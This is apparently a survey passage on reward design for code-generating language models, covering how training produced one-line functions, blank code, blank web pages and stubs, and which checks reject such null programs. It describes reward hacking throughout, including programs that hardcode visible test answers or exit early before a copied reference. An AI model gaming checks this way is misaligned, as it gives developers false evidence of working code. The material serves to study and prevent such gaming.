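Two standard measures of diversity improved during this run, although the programs became more alike in other ways. Distinct-1 is higher when text seldom repeats a token. Self-BLEU-5 measures how many sequences of up to five tokens the samples share, so a lower value means more diversity. Korbak and colleagues think the scores improved because the programs got shorter. A function of ten tokens has few chances to repeat a token or share a sequence with another function, whereas a function of a hundred tokens can hardly avoid using `self` many times. When they counted the distinct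 tokens across 1,000 samples, they found that the trained model used far fewer than the original. Anyone who watched only the compile rate and the two diversity scores would have thought the run was going well.

They also tried a reward that looks safer, because it takes the original model into account:

$$R(x) = a(x)\,b(x)$$

Here a(x) is the probability that the original model writes program x, and b(x) is 1 if x compiles and 0 if it does not. The compile rate stayed flat for a while and then jumped to 100%, because the model had begun to write one function over and over:

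```python
def set_OwnerId(self, OwnerId):
    self.add_query_param('OwnerId', OwnerId)
```

All 16 printed samples are this function because Reinforce maximises the average reward, which is highest when the model always writes the program with the largest reward. Suppose two programs compile, and their rewards are their original probabilities, 0.002 and 0.001. A model that writes each half the time averages a reward of 0.0015, while a model that writes only the first averages 0.002. The best policy therefore writes only the compiling program that was originally most probable.

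A KL penalty also uses the original model's probabilities, but it discourages the model from concentrating on one program in this way. The researchers' own method, which trains the model toward the original model's distribution restricted to programs that compile, raised the compile rate and only slightly shortened the functions.

This is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the damage, since all the runs began with the same model. But the experiment measured length and complexity rather than usefulness. One-line functions are common in good code, and the model was given no task by which to judge its output.

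### Blank code and how CompCoder avoided it

A year later, *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described CompCoder, which also rewarded a small language model for code that compiles. The model had to complete functions whose last part was hidden and write functions from descriptions. The researchers noticed that a string of only spaces and line breaks counts as code that compiles. In the completion task, if the visible part of a function is already valid, the model can pass by adding nothing of substance. The researchers warn that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting this, but do not say how often it happened.

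CompCoder used four measures against it:

- The reward included a KL penalty.
- Rounds of reinforcement learning alternated with ordinary training on human code, and each reinforcement learning round used only 5% of the training data.
- The model had to write a minimum number of tokens. For completion this was the number of hidden tokens, and for functions written from a description it was 96, when the originals had between 128 and 170.
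- An answer made up only of whitespace counted as a failure.

With 25 tokens hidden, the share of completed functions that compiled rose from 46.8% to 94.5%, while their similarity to the original human code stayed at about 64.5 out of 100. For functions written from descriptions, the compile rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%, and similarity rose from 61.8 to 62.7. Reinforcement learning alone raised the compile rate for completed functions to 76.5%. The rest of the gain came from a second component, which learned to predict whether a program would compile and used that prediction to choose among several candidates.

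A reward for compiling therefore does not always shrink a model's programs. Wang and colleagues did not remove the four measures one at a time, so their results do not show which mattered. The minimum length and the whitespace rule stop blank answers but would allow meaningless padding. The similarity scores suggest that the model did not pad its programs, but they are weak evidence of correctness, because a function with one wrong comparison sign is almost identical to the right one. The researchers acknowledge this and propose unit tests as the next step.

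Both teams used the same Python module to check whether code was valid, so blank code would presumably have passed in the earlier experiment too. That model moved towards one-line functions instead, probably because it had learned only from functions and hardly ever produced a blank answer, and training can only reinforce what the model samples. The starting model's habits influence which of the degenerate programs that can earn a reward under the criterion actually appear.

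### Web apps that show a blank page

In the clearest recent case, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general language model with about 3 billion parameters, to build small web apps with React, a widely used interface library. Their Amazon paper, *BoT-GRPO*, is about a variant of GRPO that can give different parts of a program different advantages. In each update, the model wrote eight apps for each of eight requests. An app counted as compiling if it could be converted into a web page and displayed in a browser without an error.

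One run used only the two signals that required almost no resources. Apps that failed to compile received a large penalty, and a linter, a kind of static checker, deducted 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. These are two criteria, but neither measures whether the page shows what the user asked for.

The compile rate on new requests reached about 74%, but the apps displayed a blank page. One app printed in the paper, a "Crop Rotation Planner", begins sensibly with a heading and two labelled input boxes. The code then has class names with no closing quotation mark, followed by a string of meaningless words. A compiler would normally reject such code, so the compiler check may have been faulty, and a stricter one might have prevented this particular shortcut.

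The researchers then added a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge. It read each program and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for valid code, for doing the task and for its likely appearance. With the judge, app quality and the compile rate improved together. In the main experiments, which used both the judge and a check of screenshots, three of the training algorithms levelled off at compile rates between 88% and 94%.

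Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge is necessary, but the evidence is suggestive but thin. They ran most configurations, including these, with a single random seed and used models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters. They report that quality stagnated without the judge but give no figure for it. The judge also provided both an overall score and penalties for particular lines, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The blank pages are more convincing because they can be identified without a judge.

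### Larger models that hardly changed

Ouyang and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. They trained four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard programming problems, using one reward at a time. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token after another, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models. The format reward went to any answer that contained code, the syntax reward went to code that parsed, and the static-check reward was the score from the tool Pylint.

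The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, before and after training with each reward.

| Model | Before | Format | Syntax | Static check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.738 | 0.683 |
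| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.591 |

The two autoregressive models' scores barely changed. With only 164 problems, the scores have a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could explain each of their changes in the table. Across all five benchmarks in the study, the three weak rewards never changed a Seed-Coder score by more than 0.016. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores varied more. The static-check reward lowered its score by 0.054 on a version of HumanEval with extra tests but raised it by 0.037 on MBPP, another set of short problems.

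The exception is DiffuCoder, whose HumanEval score fell from 0.652 to 0.494 with the syntax reward, a loss of 26 problems. Its scores on the other four benchmarks fell too. The team used one seed for each run, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because the syntax reward also lowered the HumanEval score when DiffuCoder trained on easy problems (to 0.591) or medium ones (to 0.573).

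It is less clear that DiffuCoder collapsed into writing degenerate programs. It solves half of HumanEval, so it is not writing blank files for every problem. Ouyang and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the cause, but they do not report the length of DiffuCoder's programs or show examples. Rewarding DiffuCoder for passing tests, a much stronger criterion, also lowered its HumanEval score by 0.061 (last column). Some of the damage may therefore come from the way this model was trained rather than from the weakness of the syntax reward.

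### What could explain the difference

Here are the experiments side by side. "Ability" means the compile rate in the first three rows and the HumanEval score in the others.

| Model | Ability before training | KL penalty | Result of the weak reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117-million-parameter model | 56% | None | Mostly one-line functions |
| CompCoder (completion) | 47% | Yes | 94% compile, similarity to human code unchanged |
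| Qwen2.5-3B (web apps) | Near zero | Not reported | 74% compile, blank pages |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder | 88% and 85% | 0.01 | Little change |
| Dream-Coder | 70% | 0.01 | 67% with the syntax reward |
| DiffuCoder | 65% | 0.01 | 49% with the syntax reward |

Starting ability is the most promising explanation. A weak reward has little influence on a model that already earns it nearly every time. If 97% of a model's programs parse, 78% of groups of eight will contain no failures, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. At a pass rate of 56%, only about 1% of groups contain no failures. A model that solves 85% or more of HumanEval must write valid Python most of the time, so the syntax reward probably had little effect, good or bad, on the two autoregressive models.

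The four models in the study by Ouyang and colleagues fit this pattern. With the syntax reward, the weaker a model was at the start, the worse the change in its HumanEval score. DiffuCoder also lost most when it trained on the hardest problems, where its own attempts were presumably worst. But four models is a very small sample, and Dream-Coder lost far less than DiffuCoder despite starting only slightly ahead. The study also does not report how often each model's programs parsed before training, which would test the idea directly.

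**The amount of training** cannot explain the results by itself. The two autoregressive models hardly changed in up to 719 updates, while the 117-million-parameter model shrank its functions within 250. The smaller model used far more programs per update, so it learned from about 512,000 in total, compared with at most 23,000 for each autoregressive model. But DiffuCoder got much worse after learning from the fewest programs, at most about 7,200. The autoregressive models might eventually have drifted, and ruling that out would take a longer run.

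The KL penalty may well explain the contrast between the two older experiments. Both used small models of the same family and the same kind of compile check, but only the run without a penalty ended in one-liners. CompCoder also had a minimum length, a whitespace rule and continued training on human code, any of which could have prevented this on its own. The penalty cannot explain why DiffuCoder fared worse than the other three models, since all four had the same penalty weight of 0.01. Every 64 updates, the researchers moved each model's reference model partway towards the current model, so the penalty slowed the models' drift but did not keep them close to where they started.

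**Model type** is harder to judge because the diffusion models differed from the autoregressive ones in much more than design. Their answers were limited to 256 tokens instead of 2,048, they learned from 10 programs per update instead of 32, and their training algorithm allowed larger changes at each update. Their rewards were also unscaled, while the autoregressive runs scaled theirs, presumably by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. The models with scaled rewards were the stable ones, which counts against the idea that GRPO's scaling caused the damage.

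Ouyang and colleagues propose that an autoregressive model can respond to a reward by changing the length of its answers, while a diffusion model's answers have a fixed length, so it must change the tokens themselves, which is more disruptive. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and two results give reason to doubt it. Dream-Coder, also a diffusion model with the same settings, lost much less on HumanEval and improved on MBPP. The 117-million-parameter model was autoregressive and failed by shortening its functions, so the freedom to change length offers little protection. DiffuCoder may simply be easy to disturb, since its HumanEval score also fell under every combination of rewards the team tried.

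Part of the disagreement may also come from what the researchers measured. The 2021 experiment measured program length and complexity, while the 2026 study of four models measured how many problems the models solved. A model could write shorter programs and still solve just as many short problems, so the stable scores of the autoregressive models do not prove that their programs stayed the same. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train one model from several starting points, with and without a KL penalty and with several seeds, and record length, parse rate and correctness each time.

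Until then, the most useful number is how often the starting model already meets the criterion, which a designer can measure before training. If the rate is close to 100%, a reward for that criterion will probably do little and is hardly worth adding. If the rate is low, the reward will push the model strongly towards either better programs or degenerate ones.

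## Choosing checks that a trivial program fails

If a null program scores well under a reward, the designer can add a criterion that the program fails. The options below are ordered roughly by the resources they need, from least to most. Each lets some trivial programs through, so the designer needs to know which ones.

### Size, output and response to input

The simplest check to add is a minimum program size. Counting characters or lines invites padding, so it is better to count syntax tree nodes, ignoring comments. In Python's own syntax tree, leaving out bookkeeping nodes, the correct one-line solution to the summing task has 13 nodes. A blank file has 1, and the `pass` stub and `print(6)` have 5 each, so a minimum of six nodes would reject all three. But the program that hides its errors has 14 nodes, so any minimum that rejects it would also reject the correct solution. Fifty lines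 of `x = 0` would also meet almost any minimum.

Another option is to run the program and require it to print something other than whitespace. Of the four null programs tested earlier, only `print(6)` passes.

To reject constants, the checker can run the program on two inputs and require different outputs. The simplest program that still passes is an echo:

```python
print(input())
```

If a check only requires different outputs for two different inputs, a program that prints a random number can pass it. To prevent this, the checker can also run one input twice and require the same output both times. The designer has to choose inputs whose correct answers differ, because otherwise the check would reject a correct program. Two inputs often have the same correct answer on a yes-or-no task.

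A stricter check specifies how the output should change when the input changes. If a program is meant to sum a list of numbers, reversing the list should leave the output the same, and appending a 10 should raise it by 10. A program that just returns its input fails both tests, and the designer doesn't need to work out any correct sums. But a program whose result is always one too high still passes.

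### Similarity to a reference solution

If the training data includes a correct solution to each task, the reward can measure how closely a generated program resembles it. PPOCoder, the system described in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses two such scores:

$$R_{\text{ast}} = \frac{|T(\hat y) \cap T(y)|}{|T(y)|} \qquad R_{\text{dfg}} = \frac{|E(\hat y) \cap E(y)|}{|E(y)|}$$

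Here ŷ is the generated program and y is the reference solution. T is the set of sub-trees in a program's syntax tree. E is the set of links in its data-flow graph, each connecting a variable to another that supplies its value. Each score is the share of the reference's sub-trees or links that the generated program matches, so a program loses credit for leaving something out but not for adding something.

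The table shows the first score for the summing task, counting one sub-tree rooted at each of the 13 nodes in the correct one-line solution. PPOCoder's parser may divide the code differently.

| Program | Sub-trees matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank file or stub | 0 | 0 |
| `print(6)` | 1 | 0.08 |
| Program that hides its errors | 6 | 0.46 |
| Correct solution that adds the numbers in a loop | 6 | 0.46 |
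| Program that drops repeated numbers | 9 | 0.69 |

The score separates the shortest null programs from real attempts. But a correct loop scores no higher than a program that never prints a sum, and a wrong program scores higher than both. The data-flow score does not help here, because the one-line solution has no variables. In a longer version that stores the input in `numbers` and the result in `total`, replacing `sum` with `max` would leave the data flow unchanged. A program that exits immediately but includes a copy of the reference after the exit would score close to 1 on both measures.

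PPOCoder adds these scores to a compiler signal and a KL penalty. In a Python completion task, it raised the share of programs that compiled from 52.14% to 97.68%. The completions' similarity to the original code, measured by character edits, rose from 68.54 to 69.22. The paper concludes that the model did not achieve this by writing simple code that compiles easily, which is reasonable because stubs would have lowered the similarity. The similarity score is weaker evidence that the programs worked, because the reward favoured resemblance to the reference.

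Its results for translation between programming languages are mixed. From Python to C, the compile rate rose from 70.81% to 95.80%, but CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that includes syntax and data-flow matching, fell from 56.83 to 52.15. Translation from Java to C showed the same pattern. When tests are available, Masud and colleagues recommend using similarity only to supplement them.

### Unit tests

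Unit tests reject a program that echoes its input and most programs that return a constant, but a constant can pass a small suite. Suppose the correct answer to each test is equally likely to be yes or no. With three tests, there is a 25% chance that all the correct answers are the same, in which case a program that always returns that answer passes the whole suite. With ten tests, the chance is about 0.2%.

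A program can also store the answers to the tests:

```python
print({"1 2 3": 6, "4 5": 9}[input()])
```

This program passes both tests for the summing task and crashes on any other input. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, counts a solution as a hack if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns a fixed value such as `True` that passes them without solving the task. The paper also notes that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove a hack, since a genuine attempt with a bug can do the same.

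#### Measuring a suite with deliberate bugs

Mutation testing measures how many bugs a test suite can detect. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, a tool makes small changes to a program to produce faulty copies, called *mutants*, and runs the tests on each one. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Here are four mutants of the summing program:

| Deliberate bug | Output for `1 2 3` (correct: 6) | Output for `4 5` (correct: 9) | Detected? |
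|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the largest number instead of the sum | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Skips the first number | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Drops repeated numbers | 6 | 9 | No |
| Ignores minus signs | 6 | 9 | No |

The mutation score is 50%. Adding the input `2 2 -1`, whose correct sum is 3, raises it to 100%, because the last two mutants print 1 and 5.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, would have missed the problem. A single test executes the whole one-line solution, so coverage is 100% even for a suite that `print(6)` passes. For this reason, *MIST-RL* (2026) recommends mutation scores over line coverage. It also recommends judging each new test by what it adds to the existing suite. For a training reward, the mutants should include the null programs.

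Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify all such mutants, but that they are usually rare enough to ignore. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) suggests running the surviving mutants on a much larger suite. Any mutant that fails there exposes a gap in the original tests.

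New tests can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore ran its generated tests on solutions known to be correct. For one problem, the new tests rejected many wrong programs and almost no correct ones. For another, they caught a wrong program, but their inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions timed out. Other tests used inputs that the task did not allow.

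#### How often weak suites reward wrong programs

Weak test suites are common in training data. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 software-repair tasks whose tests failed the faulty code and passed the known fix. For 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch also earned full reward. They explain that developers usually write such tests when they already have the fix, to catch that particular bug if it returns, not to reject every wrong fix.

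How much this harms training is less clear. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one version and from about 105 generated tests per task in the other. After 400 updates with five seeds each, the version trained with the larger suites scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

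Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward from a smaller suite but failed the larger one, and close to half were verifiably wrong. Their share did not grow after the first few updates. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and the programs looked like real attempts to solve the problem. In this experiment, weak tests therefore rewarded mistakes the model already made but did not cause a collapse into degenerate programs.

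Three other experiments found more harm:

- Liu and colleagues compared original and strengthened tests in training a 4-billion-parameter model. The strengthened tests improved its performance on held-out tasks, even though they made it look less successful on the training tasks.
- *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) mixed problems with weak tests into its training set, and performance declined. The paper suspects that the model learned to ignore unusual cases or to write solutions that were too slow.
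- *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) found that stronger generated tests gave more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems than public tests, though the comparison also changed the software that ran the programs.

The difficulty of the tasks may explain the difference. Zhang used short functions, which have few unusual cases to get wrong, while the other experiments used repository repairs and harder programming problems. A designer can estimate the risk before training with Zhang's audit, in which Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the small suite but failed the large one. These counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80).

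### Judges and discriminators

A language-model judge reads the request and the program and returns a score. It needs no tests or reference solution, so it suits tasks such as web pages, where correct output is hard to specify. In *BoT-GRPO*, the blank pages appeared in the run that had no judge.

Judges are better at spotting obvious failures than subtle ones. Zhang cites work in which language models detected unambiguous reward hacking well, and other work showing that the errors of stronger generators are harder to detect. In Zhang's exploratory test, two leading models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs that had passed the tests. A judge is therefore good at rejecting stubs and blank pages, but may still accept a plausible program with a mistake in its central step. Liu and colleagues reduced this weakness by requiring their judge to write wrong patches and run them against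 the tests, instead of assessing the tests by reading them.

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell generated programs from real ones. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, used one in a method called RLCF. They foresaw that a model rewarded only for avoiding compiler errors could "cheat" by terminating the program immediately. Their reward therefore compares each generated program with a real solution to the same task. If the generated program does not compile, the reward is −1. If it does, the discriminator gives each program a score s for how likely it is to be the real one, and the reward is

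$$r = \tanh\big(s(x, \hat y) - s(x, y)\big)$$

where x is the task, ŷ the generated program and y the real solution. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A program that terminates at once should look unlike the real solution and get a negative reward.

Jain and colleagues tested RLCF on short Java problems. For the 770-million-parameter CodeT5, the compile rate rose from 56.4% to 62.7%, and the share of programs that passed all tests rose from 4.2% to 6.3%. Two other models also improved on both measures, although one gained only 0.15 points in pass rate. These results make it unlikely that the models were just terminating early. However, the researchers did not train a model with the compiler reward alone, so they did not test whether the cheating they predicted would occur.

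They also compared a fixed discriminator with one that was updated during training, which might catch new exploits as they appeared. Neither was clearly better. They suggest that their KL penalty may have kept the generator close enough to its starting point for the fixed discriminator to remain accurate. Since a discriminator does not run the program, typical-looking code that solves the wrong problem can still score well.

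| Check | What it needs | Null programs it rejects | Trivial or wrong program that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | A parser | Blank file, stub, `print(6)` | Fifty lines of `x = 0` |
| Printed output | One run | Blank file, stub, program that hides its errors | `print(6)` |
| Output that changes with the input | Two or more runs | All of the above | `print(input())` |
| Similarity to a reference | A correct solution | Blank file, stub, `print(6)` | An early exit followed by a copy of the reference |
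| Unit tests | Known answers and one run per test | All of the above and the echo, if the tests are varied | A table of the tested inputs and their answers |
| Language-model judge | A call to a capable model | Obvious stubs and constants | Plausible code with a mistake in its central step |
| Discriminator | Real solutions and a trained model | Programs that look unlike real solutions | Typical-looking code for a different problem |

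### When one criterion is enough

A designer may not need a second check if a program that does nothing fails the first. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They placed a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, in a simulated network of Linux systems and told it to free up storage space. The model explored, listed strategies and wrote code to carry them out. The researchers then fine-tuned the model only on attempts that produced a net gain in free space. A blank program frees no space, so it never enters the training data.

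The experiment had three versions, which differed in the past data used for each round of training. The table gives the share of total space that each version freed in separate test runs. "Final" means after 12 rounds of training.

| Version | Training data | Space freed before training | Best result | Final result | Final HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All past datasets | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% | 75.6 |
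| Miri | Three most recent datasets | 3.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 74.1 |
| Katalin | Three best-scoring past datasets | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% | 74.2 |

The original model scored 77.6 on HumanEval, so the losses in general coding ability were between 2 and 3.5 points. Each loss is small enough to be due to chance, although all three models declined.

Katalin improved for several rounds and then lost most of its gains. Dodgson and colleagues think its best datasets came from different periods and contained strategies that did not work well together. This is plausible, but they tried each rule only once. The paper also gives two descriptions of Katalin's rule, choosing the datasets with the most code that ran and choosing those that freed the most space, and the datasets listed do not fully match either. Katalin's last two rounds used the same three datasets, so the second poor result is weak evidence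 of a continuing decline.

The experiment shows that a model can improve for many rounds under one criterion that requires a real effect, but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that such a criterion makes optimising a proxy impossible. A short command that deletes everything frees a lot of space, whether or not anyone needed the files. The models sometimes damaged the simulated systems so badly that the researchers had to generate new ones. For this criterion, the null-program test should include both a blank file and a program that deletes indiscriminately.

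By the middle of the experiment, the code that Terese and Katalin wrote during data collection almost never worked the first time, though most of it eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models learned to fail deliberately because the error messages were informative. A simpler explanation is that the researchers gave equal credit to every step of a successful attempt, including the failed code before a correction, which trained the models to write failing code.

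*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a different single criterion, one that a generator cannot satisfy for long by writing programs that do nothing. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, and a second model, the learner, predicts their output one byte at a time. Every program in this language runs without an error, so a reward for doing so would be useless. If a program stops early, the system fills the rest of its output with zeros.

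The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can make its output as hard as it likes by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead chose

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|$$

Here L is the learner's prediction error on output y, and its gradient gives the direction in which the learner's parameters θ would have to change to reduce that error. The second part is the direction in which the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far, with P adjusting the scale of each parameter. The reward is large when learning from the output would extend the learner's recent progress. It is small when the learner has already mastered the output, because the gradient is close to zero, and when the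 output is random, because the gradient has no consistent relation to earlier learning.

A blank program produces only zeros, which the learner soon predicts perfectly. Its reward then disappears, whereas a check that the program runs without an error would reward it forever. The reward also disappears for any other kind of program that the generator repeats until the learner has mastered it.

The researchers tested the reward by measuring how well small learners predicted ordinary text they had never trained on. The error was 5.34 bits per byte with this reward, 5.96 when they shuffled the rewards among the programs, and 7.75 when they replaced the generator with random programs. Guessing uniformly would give 8. The reward therefore provides useful information about a program's value as training data, but not about whether the program does what a user asked. For example, a correct summing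 program would receive almost no reward once the learner could predict its output.

One criterion is enough to exclude blank programs in both experiments, as it was with the all-or-nothing tests in *Agnostics*. How much reward null programs receive matters more than the number of criteria.

### A rule for adding checks

Each check added to prevent degenerate programs should reject at least one null program that the existing checks accept. These six null programs for the summing task all run without an error on the two test inputs: the blank file, the stub, the program that hides its errors, `print(6)`, the echo and the table of stored answers.

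Requiring printed output rejects the blank file, the stub and the program that hides its errors. Requiring the output to change with the input rejects those three and `print(6)`, which makes the first check redundant. The two unit tests reject all four and the program that echoes its input, so the second check is redundant too. The table of stored answers passes both unit tests but fails a third whose input is not in the table. A judge would add nothing against these six programs, but might be worth using for a task without known answers.

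A redundant check can still be useful, for example by saving time spent running tests on blank files or by giving a weak generator an earlier training signal. Designers can test whether it helps by training with and without it. Masud and colleagues recommend comparing the runs by performance on the actual task, because removing any part of the reward changes the total.

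## Combining several checks into one reward

Rewarding easy checks as well as hard ones gives a weak generator an early training signal. It also rewards trivial programs, and if they get enough reward from the easy checks, a generator scores higher by writing stubs than by attempting the task. Whether this happens depends on how the reward combines the checks and how often the generator's real attempts fail.

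### Sums, gates and ladders

Let e be 1 if a program passes the easy checks, such as running without an error, and 0 if it does not. Let c be 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. A *weighted sum* adds the two:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w\,e + (1-w)\,c$$

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the full reward that the easy checks carry.

A *gate* is a criterion g that a program must meet before anything else earns reward:

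$$R_{\text{gate}} = g\,\big[a + (1-a)\,s\big]$$

Here a is the reward for passing the gate, and s is a score from 0 to 1 for another quality, such as speed.

A *ladder* pays according to the last step k that a program completes:

$$R_{\text{ladder}} = v_k, \qquad v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_K$$

A program cannot pass the tests without running, so the weighted sum above has only three possible values: 0 for a crash, w for a program that runs but fails the tests, and 1 for a correct program. This makes it equivalent to a ladder, in which each criterion counts only if the program meets the earlier ones. Sums and ladders differ only when a program can meet a later criterion without meeting an earlier one. For example, a wrong program can be fast, and a sum of correctness and speed would reward it for that.

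When one criterion is a gate for the reward, it should be one that every null program fails. If the gate is running without an error and the score is speed, a blank file passes the gate and finishes faster than any useful program. If the gate is passing the tests, the blank file gets no reward.

### When a stub earns more than an honest attempt

Suppose a stub always passes the easy checks and never passes the tests. Under the weighted sum it earns w every time. An honest attempt passes the easy checks with probability q and the tests with probability p, so on average it earns wq + (1−w)p. The attempt pays better if

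$$wq + (1-w)p > w$$

Moving the terms with w to one side gives p > w(p + 1 − q), and therefore

$$w < \frac{p}{p + 1 - q}$$

With q = 0.6 and p = 0.2, the limit is 0.2/0.6, or one third. At w = 0.5, the stub earns 0.5, more than the attempt's average of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. At w = 0.1, the stub earns only 0.1, while the attempt averages 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Since 1 − q is the share of attempts that fail the easy checks, the limit equals the number of correct attempts divided by the total number of correct and crashing attempts. Programs that run but give wrong answers do not affect the limit, because they earn the same reward as a stub. The 100 samples for the summing task included 5 correct programs and 70 crashes, so the easy checks could safely carry at most 5/75 of the reward, or about 7%. In the earlier example, which gave 0.4 for running and a further 1.0 for passing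 the tests, they carried 29%.

| Chance of passing the tests (p) | Chance of passing the easy checks (q) | Highest safe weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 20% | 90% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 83% |

A common choice is to weight the two parts equally (w = 0.5). The condition then becomes p > 1 − q, so correct programs must be more common than crashes.

A designer can estimate p and q by sampling from the starting generator, but an average over all tasks can be misleading. If the generator always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average p is 20%, but p is zero on every unsolved task. If any attempts at those unsolved tasks crash, a stub earns more reward there at every positive weight. Such tasks do the most harm when they make up much of the training set, and a designer who finds many of them can leave them out until the generator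 improves.

### Four published sets of values

Several published rewards for code are tiered, and their values differ enough to change whether training favors a stub. The table rescales four of them linearly so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. This does not change which programs score above average.

| Reward | Does not compile | Crashes | Runs but prints nothing | Prints a wrong answer | Correct |
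|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| SecureCodeRL, functional part | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 or more | 1 |
| RLPF | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 to 1 |
| Prolog study | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

#### PPOCoder

When tests are available, PPOCoder's compiler signal is +1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. A stub that runs gets −0.3. An honest attempt averages more than that only if

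$$1.3\,p > 0.3\,r + 0.7\,k$$

where r is the share of attempts that crash and k the share that do not compile. Take the attempt from before, which is correct 20% of the time and fails the easy checks 40% of the time. If all those failures are crashes, it beats the stub (0.26 against 0.12). If they are all compile errors, it narrowly loses (0.26 against 0.28).

The model in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* was much weaker than that. Before this training, the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 solved 1.30% of the test problems in APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, on the first try. At that rate, even if every attempt compiles, attempts earn more reward on average than a stub only if fewer than about 6% of them crash. By these four values alone, stubs would probably have earned the model more. Its success rate nevertheless rose to 1.74%.

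The rest of the reward could explain this. A stub gets almost nothing from PPOCoder's two scores for similarity to the reference solution. An attempt that crashes gets −0.6 plus those scores, so it overtakes the stub once they add up to 0.3. The KL penalty also discourages a sudden move to stubs. The similarity scores have to close a larger gap when there are no tests and the compiler signal depends only on whether the code compiles. A stub then gets +1, while an attempt that compiles half the time averages 0, so its similarity scores must add up to 1 out of a possible 2 to match the stub.

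#### SecureCodeRL

Sijwali and Saha designed their ladder for the opposite problem, a reward so strict that the model learns nothing. They wanted a program that prints nothing, often because of one missing `print`, to score higher than one with a syntax error. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

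This strongly favors a printing stub. On the summing task, `print(6)` passes one of the two tests and earns 0.8. The 100 samples average about 0.33 if the crashing programs have valid syntax, less than the 0.4 a blank file earns. A stronger generator has the same problem. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was the best model in their benchmark, but its invalid programs alone would lower its reward by as much as passing a quarter of all tests would raise it, before counting crashes or silent programs.

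The full reward is 0.6 times the ladder score plus 0.4 times a security score, which the static analyser Bandit lowers when it finds risky code. A stub has no risky code, so it gets the entire 0.4 for security. A blank file scores 0.64 in total, and a program that prints a constant scores at least 0.76. A correct program with the worst possible security score gets 0.6, less than either stub.

There is very little evidence on how this reward works in practice. Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B with PPO and tested each version on 20 prompts. The version they trained longest wrote valid Python for 12 of the prompts, compared with 9 before reinforcement learning, and one of its programs passed at least one test. The other two trained versions wrote valid Python for only 3 and 5 prompts and passed no tests. They call the study a pilot and acknowledge that they did not compare this reward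 with an all-or-nothing one.

The reported average rewards also do not match the ladder. Every program got the full security score, which contributes 0.40, but the averages are only 0.40 and 0.41. If 60% of the programs have valid syntax, the ladder should add at least 0.07 more. The evaluation probably used the plain share of tests passed instead of the ladder, so we can't tell from the averages how much reward the models got from the lower steps. The researchers mention that the best version seemed to write longer and more varied programs, which is weak evidence against a collapse into stubs.

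#### RLPF

Jing and colleagues kept the rewards for failure small. A failed attempt scores −0.05 if the answer contains no program, 0.00 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if its output is wrong. Every correct program gets at least 0.15. Faster programs get more, according to

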